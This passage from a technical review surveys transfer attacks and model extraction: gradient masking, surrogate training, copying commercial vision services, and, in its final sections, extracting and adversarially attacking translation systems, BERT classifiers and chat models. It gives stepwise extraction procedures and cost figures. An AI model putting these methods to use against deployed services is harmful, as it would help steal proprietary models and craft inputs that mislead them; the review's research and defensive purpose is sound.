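| One step along the surrogate's gradient | 0.2 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Random step of 0.02, then one step along the target's gradient | 0.16 or 0.2 | −0.4 or −0.8 | Yes |

The first attack makes the target more confident in the right answer. The last attack uses the same weights but succeeds because it first leaves the strip.

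Tramèr and colleagues found that models with this kind of adversarial training remained vulnerable both to perturbations computed on undefended models and to a single-step attack that begins with a small random step. *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise describes the decision boundaries of such models as unchanged by the training.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose adding adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. The model being trained can't lower its loss on these examples by distorting its own gradient, because another model's gradient produced them. On ImageNet, this gave strong robustness to black-box attacks.

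### What a better white-box attack changes

The attack, rather than the copy, could have caused these failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) supports this view. It presents a technique for each of the three kinds of gradient masking, and these techniques circumvented seven of the nine defences that one major conference had accepted that year.

An attacker who knows the rounding target's weights can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient but keep it when checking the answer. The gradient is then (1, 2), and FGSM finds the same successful input, (0.1, 0.1), as it did on the surrogate.

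A capable attacker with an exact copy can always do at least as well as one without it, because they can also train a smooth surrogate, craft adversarial examples on it, and test them on the copy before sending any to the target. So if a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack was not the best one available.

Exact weights are enough for a strong attack only if the attacker uses them well. An attacker who runs standard FGSM on a perfect copy and sees it fail may wrongly conclude that the target is robust. A ranking of surrogates may also change with the attack used to compare them.

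A surrogate trained on the target's answers may also avoid the masking altogether. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) cites earlier work in which Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on a target's answers and used it to get past defensive distillation, a defence that blocks gradients. The paper extends this approach to an attacker who can see the target's logits. The attacker adds random noise of different strengths to the images they want to attack, records the target's logits for the noisy images, and trains a surrogate to match those logits.

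The noise shows how the target's scores change over a distance larger than the masked region. In the one-dimensional example, the target's score is 1.3 at $d = -0.05$ and 0.7 at $d = 0.05$. The line through these points has a slope of −6, which has the right sign even though the gradient at $d = 0$ is +10.

Hashemi and colleagues tested their method against four defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two meant to make a model robust and two meant to detect adversarial examples. They report that it found adversarial examples that two earlier black-box attacks could not. The attack checks its candidates against the target and adjusts them, so this isn't a pure test of transfer. But the result suggests that a surrogate should match the target's answers throughout a neighbourhood of the image, and that matching the target's gradient at the image itself can weaken the attack.

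### Why a smoother surrogate can do better

A surrogate that resembles the target less can have an advantage over a closer copy even if neither model masks its gradient, because less of its gradient may be specific to the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that surrogates with less variable losses attack better, which is consistent with this explanation.

Suppose a target's gradient has a part of length 1 shared with other models and a part of length 3 specific to the target, perpendicular to each other. A surrogate with the same architecture might have the same proportions, with its specific part perpendicular to the target's. Its gradient alignment with the target is then $1/(\sqrt{10}\cdot\sqrt{10}) = 0.10$. A simpler or smoother surrogate might capture only 0.8 of the shared part but have a specific part of just 1. Its alignment is

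$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2+1^2}\cdot\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.20.$$

The simpler model has captured less of what the target has learned, but following its gradient is twice as effective. This advantage disappears if smoothing removes too much of the shared part. For example, with a shared part of 0.1 and a specific part of 0.5, the alignment falls to about 0.06.

Slightly robust models are useful surrogates, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) uses their features for targeted attacks. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on patterns that tiny perturbations can reverse. Training against very small perturbations may remove more of the patterns specific to that model than of the patterns it shares with other models, which could explain why it works well as a surrogate.

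*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also examines other training methods, including mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Developers use both to make classifiers more accurate. The table shows how often untargeted attacks with changes of up to 8/255 fooled four targets.

| Surrogate's training | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
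|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Mixup, weaker setting | 57.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 74.0% |
| Mixup, stronger setting | 31.3% | 27.6% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| CutMix, weaker setting | 46.4% | 37.6% | 45.6% | 62.8% |
| CutMix, stronger setting | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |

With the stronger form of CutMix, the success rate fell by about three-quarters or more on every target. Larger perturbations didn't close the gap. At 16/255, adversarial examples from the standard surrogate fooled the ResNet-50 92.8% of the time, compared with 29.4% for those from the CutMix surrogate. A training method that makes a model better at its task can therefore make it a much worse surrogate.

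### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about adversarially trained surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, conclude that these surrogates produce adversarial examples that transfer better than those from standard models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, find no consistent relationship between how robust a defended surrogate is and how well its examples transfer.

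The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Surrogates | 4 architectures, each with standard and adversarial training | 18 models, 6 of them defended, plus 10 defended models for the correlation test |
| Targets | 8 larger architectures, each with both kinds of training | 78 CIFAR-10 models and 85 ImageNet models |
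| Attacks | One, with gradients averaged over brighter and darker versions of the image | Nine |
| Largest change per pixel | 16/255 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |
| Measure | Target's accuracy under attack | Target's error rate under attack |

The main claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Awad and colleagues compared robust surrogates with standard ones, while Fenaux and colleagues, in their correlation test, compared robust surrogates with each other. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten models to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

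That is weak evidence that robustness doesn't matter. With ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation coefficient would also miss a pattern in which moderately robust surrogates attack best and the least and most robust ones do worse.

Both studies also test robust and standard surrogates on ImageNet, where their results are easier to compare. The table shows the target's error rate. Awad and colleagues reported accuracies, which are converted to error rates here. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate shown is the one in the middle of their robustness ranking.

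| Surrogate and target | Fenaux and colleagues, 4/255 | Awad and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate, standard target | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Robust surrogate, standard target | 32.4% | 73.4% |
| Standard surrogate, robust target | 30.0% | 51.9% |
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 32.6% | 86.8% |
| No attack, standard target | 24.2% | – |
| No attack, robust target | 28.3% | 31% to 41% |

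The studies agree that robust surrogates attack robust targets better than standard surrogates do, but they conflict on standard targets. Fenaux and colleagues found that replacing a standard surrogate with a robust one removes most of the attack's effect, while Awad and colleagues found that it makes the attack somewhat stronger.

The perturbation budgets are a likely reason. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, then attacked with changes of 16/255. White-box PGD at 5/255 reduces these models' accuracy to between 2.8% and 12.8%, so they have little robustness left at 16/255. This makes them similar to the slightly robust surrogates that earlier work had found useful. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection that tests ImageNet models at 4/255, and attacked at the same budget, where an attack may often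 fail to fool even the surrogate.

Neither study tested this explanation by varying the strength of the surrogate's adversarial training while keeping the attack and budget fixed. The studies also differ in their attacks and model collections, so the budgets may not be the whole reason.

The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, support the idea that too much robustness is the problem. LGV continues to train the surrogate with a high learning rate before attacking. Starting from the middle-ranked defended surrogate, it raised the average error of undefended CIFAR-10 targets to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 29.8%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes the surrogate's robustness because it includes no adversarial examples.

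### What similarly trained models share

Attacks on defended targets transferred better from surrogates trained like the target. On CIFAR-10, defended targets misclassified 12.3% of unmodified images. Attacks from standard surrogates raised this to 14.8% on average, and attacks from the three defended surrogates raised it to between 19.4% and 21.3%. The strongest combination of attack and surrogate reached 29.5%. Studies that use only standard surrogates can therefore make a defended target look safer than it is.

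These surrogates weren't copied from their targets, so the advantage came from similar training, not similar weights. Awad and colleagues attribute it to features that robust models share. They compared which pixels in one photograph of an ostrich influenced a robust and a standard DenseNet-121. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape is more likely to affect other models than one that disrupts a particular texture. One image can only illustrate this idea, but the error rates fit it.

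Similar architecture still helped in some cases. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between standard models from the same family, for example from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201 and from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't rely on having a model from the same family, and may do better with a slightly robust surrogate.

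Fenaux and colleagues modelled the attack as a game in which the attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate and the defender chooses whether to defend the target. Revealing the defender's choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by no more than 1.04 percentage points. In most of these games, both sides should usually choose a defended model anyway.

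### Copying an adversarially trained target

*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) found that adversarial training made target models slightly easier to copy. On one task, the targets were ResNet-34 networks that read house numbers from photographs, and the surrogates were VGG-16 networks trained on the targets' class probabilities for ImageNet pictures. With 15,000 queries, agreement between surrogate and target was 57.5% for a standard target and 65.8% for one adversarially trained with PGD and changes of up to 0.10. With 50,000 queries, agreement was 84.8% and 86.3% respectively.

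Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of robust targets classified adversarial examples more accurately than copies of standard targets did, and conclude that robustness passes from target to copy. But they describe these examples as crafted to fool the target. A copy can classify such examples correctly because they transfer poorly to it, which they also suggest as a possible explanation. Testing whether the copy is robust requires attacking it directly.

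Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, did this. Their target was a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had 5,000 images and saw only labels. They developed a method that queries the target with images near the point where many decision boundaries meet:

1. The attacker adds a little noise to an image and changes it in small steps until the surrogate gives all ten classes nearly equal probability.
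2. The attacker sends the changed image to the target and records the label.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on that label and repeats the process with the updated surrogate.

They compared the resulting surrogates with others trained on different queries, and attacked each surrogate directly using AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255.

| Queries | Surrogate | Agreement with target | Surrogate's accuracy under attack |
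|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | ResNet-18 | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Doubling algorithm of Papernot and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| Uncertain images | ResNet-18 | 82.3% | 29.1% |
| Uncertain images | Wide ResNet | 83.9% | 30.7% |
| Uncertain images | MobileNetV2 | 78.5% | 23.9% |

The surrogate trained on unmodified images and the ResNet-18 trained on uncertain images agreed with the target almost equally often, but only the one trained on uncertain images was robust. A surrogate can therefore copy the target's natural behaviour without copying its robustness. Sharing the target's architecture wasn't necessary, since the Wide ResNet agreed with the target slightly more often than the ResNet-18 and was slightly more robust.

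Li and colleagues tested whether the uncertain images alone could have made the surrogate robust, whatever labels the target gave them, by copying a target that had not been adversarially trained. The resulting surrogate was not robust, so the earlier surrogate's robustness must have come from its target's labels.

Li and colleagues report that examples crafted on the target reduced the accuracy of the target and the surrogates to similar levels, and that attacks also transferred from the surrogates to the target. Similar accuracy on both models doesn't mean the attack is strong, because a robust target can resist most of the examples its copy resists. Li and colleagues also don't compare this surrogate's attacks on the target with those of the surrogate trained on unmodified images.

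Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 7.2 to 9.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for standard surrogates. If extracted surrogates behave the same way, the robust copy should attack this target better than the fragile one, even though their agreement is almost the same. The fragile copy might work better against an ordinary target.

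Similar weights could also matter more for attacks on robust targets. The best transfer attack on defended CIFAR-10 models left about 70% of images correctly classified. Some of those images may resist any attack within the perturbation budget, while others may resist only attackers who don't have the target's weights. *DeepSteal* gave surrogates increasing shares of a target's weight bits. Repeating its experiments on adversarially trained targets and comparing the results with a strong white-box attack could help separate the two groups.

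## Attacks on commercial services and on language models

An attacker who targets a commercial service usually doesn't know its architecture, its training data or how it preprocesses inputs. The 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's services worked under these conditions, but the targets only had to recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers had supplied the training data. Three later studies attacked services that recognise photographs, but each tested only part of the question. One measured transfer to live services without copying them, another copied live services without measuring transfer, and the third copied live services but measured transfer only on local models.

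### What a service hides

An outsider can't measure the distance between a surrogate's weights and a commercial target's. Gradient alignment is nearly as hard to measure. If the service returned precise scores, an outsider could estimate the target's gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but this would take 150,528 extra queries for a single 224 by 224 colour image.

A service may also resize, compress or smooth an image before its network processes it. Adversarial examples made on an exact copy of the network may then fail to transfer. Suppose the network computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$, but the service first replaces both inputs with their average. An attacker who has the exact network but doesn't know about the averaging uses FGSM to reduce the score, which lowers $x_1$ by $\epsilon$ and raises $x_2$ by $\epsilon$. The score falls by $5\epsilon$ on the attacker's copy but stays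 the same on the service, because the two changes cancel in the average.

A surrogate with weights (1, 1) would lower both inputs by $\epsilon$, and the service's score would fall by $\epsilon$. Its weights don't match the network's, but they have the right signs for the service as a whole. A surrogate trained on the service's answers can learn the combined effect of the preprocessing and the network, whereas recovering the network's weights leaves out the preprocessing.

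It can also be unclear what counts as a wrong answer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a baseball that Amazon's service labeled "Sports" (91.7% confidence), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). These labels are reasonable, but a test that used only the top one would count the answer as an error. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which of a service's labels were acceptable for each class. They also ignored labels below a minimum confidence, which was 50% for Amazon and Google and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, whose services give many of their labels low confidence.

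### Transfer to live services without copying them

Mao and colleagues trained their surrogates on public images, without using the services' answers. For object recognition they used ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. They combined different architectures, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings. In each setting they made one adversarial example from each of 200 images, and they sent all 36,000 examples to the live services.

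They counted two kinds of success. An example is misclassified if the service returns no acceptable label for the original object, and matched if the service returns the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table shows averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
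| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The matching rate can exceed the misclassification rate, as it does for Alibaba, because a service can return both the correct label and the wrong one. The misclassification rate also includes any image the service would have got wrong without an attack. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, since the results depend on the chosen classes and the lists of acceptable labels.

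These averages are low, but they include many weak attacks. The choice of attack mattered much more than the choice of surrogate. In a regression on the misclassification rate, which service was attacked accounts for 64.5% of the variation by itself. Adding the surrogate's pretraining and training data raises this to 65.6%, and adding the attack raises it to 89.9%. Adding the ResNet's depth makes no difference.

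FGSM's misclassification rate was about 12 percentage points higher than those of the three attacks that search for the smallest change. This fits the laboratory finding that examples just past the surrogate's decision boundary transfer poorly. FGSM also did better than PGD, possibly because its perturbations have a larger Euclidean length. Mao and colleagues found that this length correlated with transfer much more strongly than the largest change to any single pixel did.

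Examples also transferred better when the surrogate gave the wrong label a much higher probability than the next most likely label. A larger gap between the two labels' logits often brought no improvement, perhaps because the probability is already close to 1 when the gap is 10 and hardly changes when it grows to 20.

Pretraining on all of ImageNet made the surrogates more accurate but lowered the average misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, pretraining raised the success rates by 1.3 to 1.9 points. No architecture was consistently best, and neither the simplest nor the deepest surrogates had a general advantage.

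The surrogates without pretraining are the most informative about weights. They started from random values and learned from about 4,000 photographs, so their raw weights are very unlikely to have resembled those of a commercial model. Yet in object recognition, their adversarial examples transferred slightly more often than those from the pretrained surrogates. This is good evidence that some transfer to real services occurs without similar weights. It doesn't show whether similar weights would have raised the transfer rates, because nobody outside the companies could build a surrogate to test that.

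### Copying a service for a few dollars

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, copied classifiers hosted by Microsoft, Clarifai, Face++, IBM and Google. Their surrogates began as public networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-50, already trained on large image collections. The researchers kept the early layers and retrained the last few in rounds:

1. The attacker changes a small set of images until the surrogate misclassifies them with low confidence, so that they lie close to its decision boundary.
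2. The attacker sends the changed images to the service and records the answers.
3. The attacker retrains the last layers on these answers and repeats the process with new images.

The table compares the accuracy of these surrogates with that of surrogates trained on the same number of randomly chosen images. A dash marks a missing price.

| Service and task | Queries | Cost | Random images | Changed images | Target |
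|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 70.03% | 76.05% | 77.93% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 79.22% | 88.14% | 90.69% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 76.10% | 91.60% | 92.10% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 58.10% | 70.76% | 72.10% |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | – | 60.10% | 88.14% | 89.22% |

The surrogates were nearly as accurate as their targets, but that doesn't guarantee high agreement. With error rates of 24% and 22% on traffic signs, the surrogate and the target could agree on as few as 54% of images.

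*CloudLeak* reports no transfer rate, although its method produces most of the data needed to calculate one. In every round, the researchers sent images that had fooled the surrogate to a live service and recorded the service's labels. They used these labels as training data but did not report how many were wrong.

These surrogates may also share weights with some of their targets. Yu and colleagues note that some services let customers train a model on a small dataset by adapting an existing one. If a service adapts a public network and the attacker starts from the same one, both models are derived from the same weights. Chen and colleagues' fingerprinting method could test for this.

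### High agreement on the service, transfer tests elsewhere

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, measured how often a surrogate model agreed with the live service it copied. They first trained the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on unlabelled images, then queried the service with the images about which the surrogate was most uncertain. After 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16, the surrogate reached 95.1% agreement with Clarifai's detector of offensive images.

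That detector has only two labels, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. Other services were harder to copy. Agreement reached 85.1% on a Clarifai service with five categories after 960 queries, but only 50.0% on a Microsoft flower classifier after 1,500 and 47.2% on a Microsoft traffic-sign classifier after 4,000.

The traffic-sign result is lower than the minimum of 54% implied by the accuracies in *CloudLeak*, which used about half as many queries. Both studies used Microsoft's service to train a target on the same dataset of German signs. The targets and test images were not identical, but the main difference may be that *CloudLeak* built its surrogates from layers pretrained on large labelled datasets.

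The two studies also conflict on which queries work best. In *CloudLeak*, images near the decision boundary were much better than random ones for copying Clarifai's detector. When Zhao and colleagues compared several earlier methods on Clarifai's detector, the one that performed closest to their own sends randomly chosen images. Clarifai could have changed its model between the studies, but no outsider could check this.

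Zhao and colleagues tested transfer only on classifiers they had trained themselves, using FGSM and surrogates trained with 2,000 queries. The agreement figures below come from VGG-13 targets. The attacker had the target's training images in the CIFAR-10 experiment and unlabelled images from other classes in the experiment on STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs.

The surrogates differ in how they learned from the unlabelled images. An autoencoder compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, while a denoising autoencoder tries to reconstruct the original from a corrupted version. MoCo and SimCLR learn to recognise when two altered images come from the same picture.

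| Data and surrogate | Agreement | Transfer, change of 0.03 | Transfer, change of 0.06 | Transfer, change of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 41.3% | 18.4% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, denoising autoencoder | 45.0% | 16.8% | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 76.4% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 70.2% | 42.7% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| STL-10, autoencoder | 36.8% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 73.8% |
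| STL-10, denoising autoencoder | 38.2% | 7.9% | 19.2% | 66.7% |
| STL-10, MoCo | 74.5% | 12.1% | 32.8% | 77.2% |
| STL-10, SimCLR | 62.4% | 12.4% | 32.0% | 75.2% |

MoCo and SimCLR produced surrogates that agreed with the target much more often than the autoencoders' surrogates did, and their adversarial examples transferred much more often when the changes to the images were small. But within each group, higher agreement did not reliably mean more transfer. On STL-10, MoCo's surrogate agreed with the target 12 percentage points more often than SimCLR's, but their transfer rates were almost the same. The denoising autoencoder's surrogates agreed with the target more often than the ordinary autoencoder's on both datasets, but their adversarial examples usually transferred less often.

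Large changes nearly erased the advantage of a better copy. On CIFAR-10, attacks from all four surrogates succeeded 86% to 90% of the time at a change of 0.15. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so the target may hardly have recognised these images. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the surrogate, but Zhao and colleagues compared their attack only with other extraction methods.

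None of these studies includes the experiment that would best connect them. That experiment would train several surrogates on a live service's answers, measure each one's agreement with the service, and send adversarial examples from all of them to that service.

### Why text changes the gradient argument

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, the linear approximation predicts that the swap changes the loss by

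$$(e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_a} L.$$

The attacker computes this for many replacements, picks the most promising ones and tests them on the surrogate. The test is necessary because two embeddings can be far apart, and an estimate based on the gradient may be inaccurate over that distance. The gradient is still useful for narrowing the search, because a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow almost a million single-token replacements.

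Gradient alignment has no clear meaning for language models, since the embeddings are weights and every model learns its own. Suppose a target has the embeddings (1, 1) for the current token, (3, 1) for replacement B and (1, 2) for replacement C, and its gradient is (1, 3). The predicted changes in loss are 2 for B and 3 for C. Rotating all these vectors by 90 degrees gives a surrogate with the embeddings (−1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−2, 1) and the gradient (−3, 1). The predicted changes are still 2 and 3, so the attacker picks C on both models, even though the two gradients are perpendicular and their alignment is 0.

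For images, both models' gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels, so their directions can be compared. For text, a fair comparison requires measuring how each token replacement changes the loss. It should also account for differences in tokenization, because the two models may split the same text into different tokens, and one replacement on the surrogate can then amount to several on the target.

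Adversarial text can transfer from a copied model to the original. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained models on the output of commercial translation services. They used these models' gradients to find inputs that also made the live services mistranslate text or leave parts of it out. In simulations, they could copy a translation system even when the copy had a different architecture from the original.

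He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers built on BERT, a public language model, in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* Adversarial examples transferred well from extracted surrogates to the target, including when their architectures differed. A surrogate that also starts from BERT may have weights similar to the target's, but similar weights can't explain transfer between different architectures.

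### How researchers now measure copies of chat models

A chat model returns whole responses, so two models rarely give exactly the same output, even when their responses mean the same thing. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods under matched conditions. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, and the surrogates started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion. The attacker saw only text. Because the two models differ in size, the distance between their weights isn't defined.

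The benchmark measures accuracy on six tasks, such as school mathematics and science questions. For similarity to the target, it uses BERTScore, which compares the wording of two responses with the help of a language model. It is scaled so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A third measure records how much a surrogate repeats itself. The researchers varied the number of queries for four of the methods:

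- SeqKD trains the surrogate on the target's full responses.
- SODA then also trains it to prefer the target's responses to its own.
- Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response.
- QEDKS generates follow-up questions from earlier answers.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Similarity, 100 queries | Similarity, 1,000 queries | Similarity, 10,000 queries |
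|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 56.3% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

More queries did not make the surrogates more similar to the target. After only 100 queries, the surrogates from all four methods were almost equally similar to it, which suggests that most of the similarity came from the starting model. With 10,000 queries, the SeqKD surrogate had become very repetitive, with 46% of its four-token sequences repeating earlier ones in the same response, compared with 12% at 100 queries.

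With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching and SeqKD had nearly the same accuracy (61.05% and 61.10%), but their similarity scores were 0.073 and 0.337. A surrogate can therefore solve the same tasks as its target without writing like it. Unlike agreement between classifiers, this similarity depends on wording, which may be only weakly related to how a model responds to adversarial input.

In another of the benchmark's tests, Liu, Zhao and colleagues examined whether a model's answers to multiple-choice questions reveal that it is a copy. The target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogates started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and used 1,000 queries. The table shows how often each model chose the target's answer on 508 questions.

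| Model | Trained on the target's responses in the experiment? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | No | 27.8% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25.2% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25.4% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |

Two of the three extracted surrogates agreed with the target slightly less often than the model they started from did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from the target's developer, agreed with it most often. Part of its lead may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions, but an attacker who wants a surrogate that behaves like the target could do better by downloading a related public model than by training one on 1,000 responses.

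It is still unknown whether such a model would also be the better surrogate for adversarial examples. The benchmark tests six extraction methods and ten defences, but not whether an input crafted on a surrogate also affects the target. All its similarity measures use ordinary prompts and questions, and agreement on ordinary inputs predicted transfer poorly for image classifiers. The benchmark's targets are open-weight models, so researchers could add a transfer test and compare how the same token replacements change the loss of the surrogate and the target.
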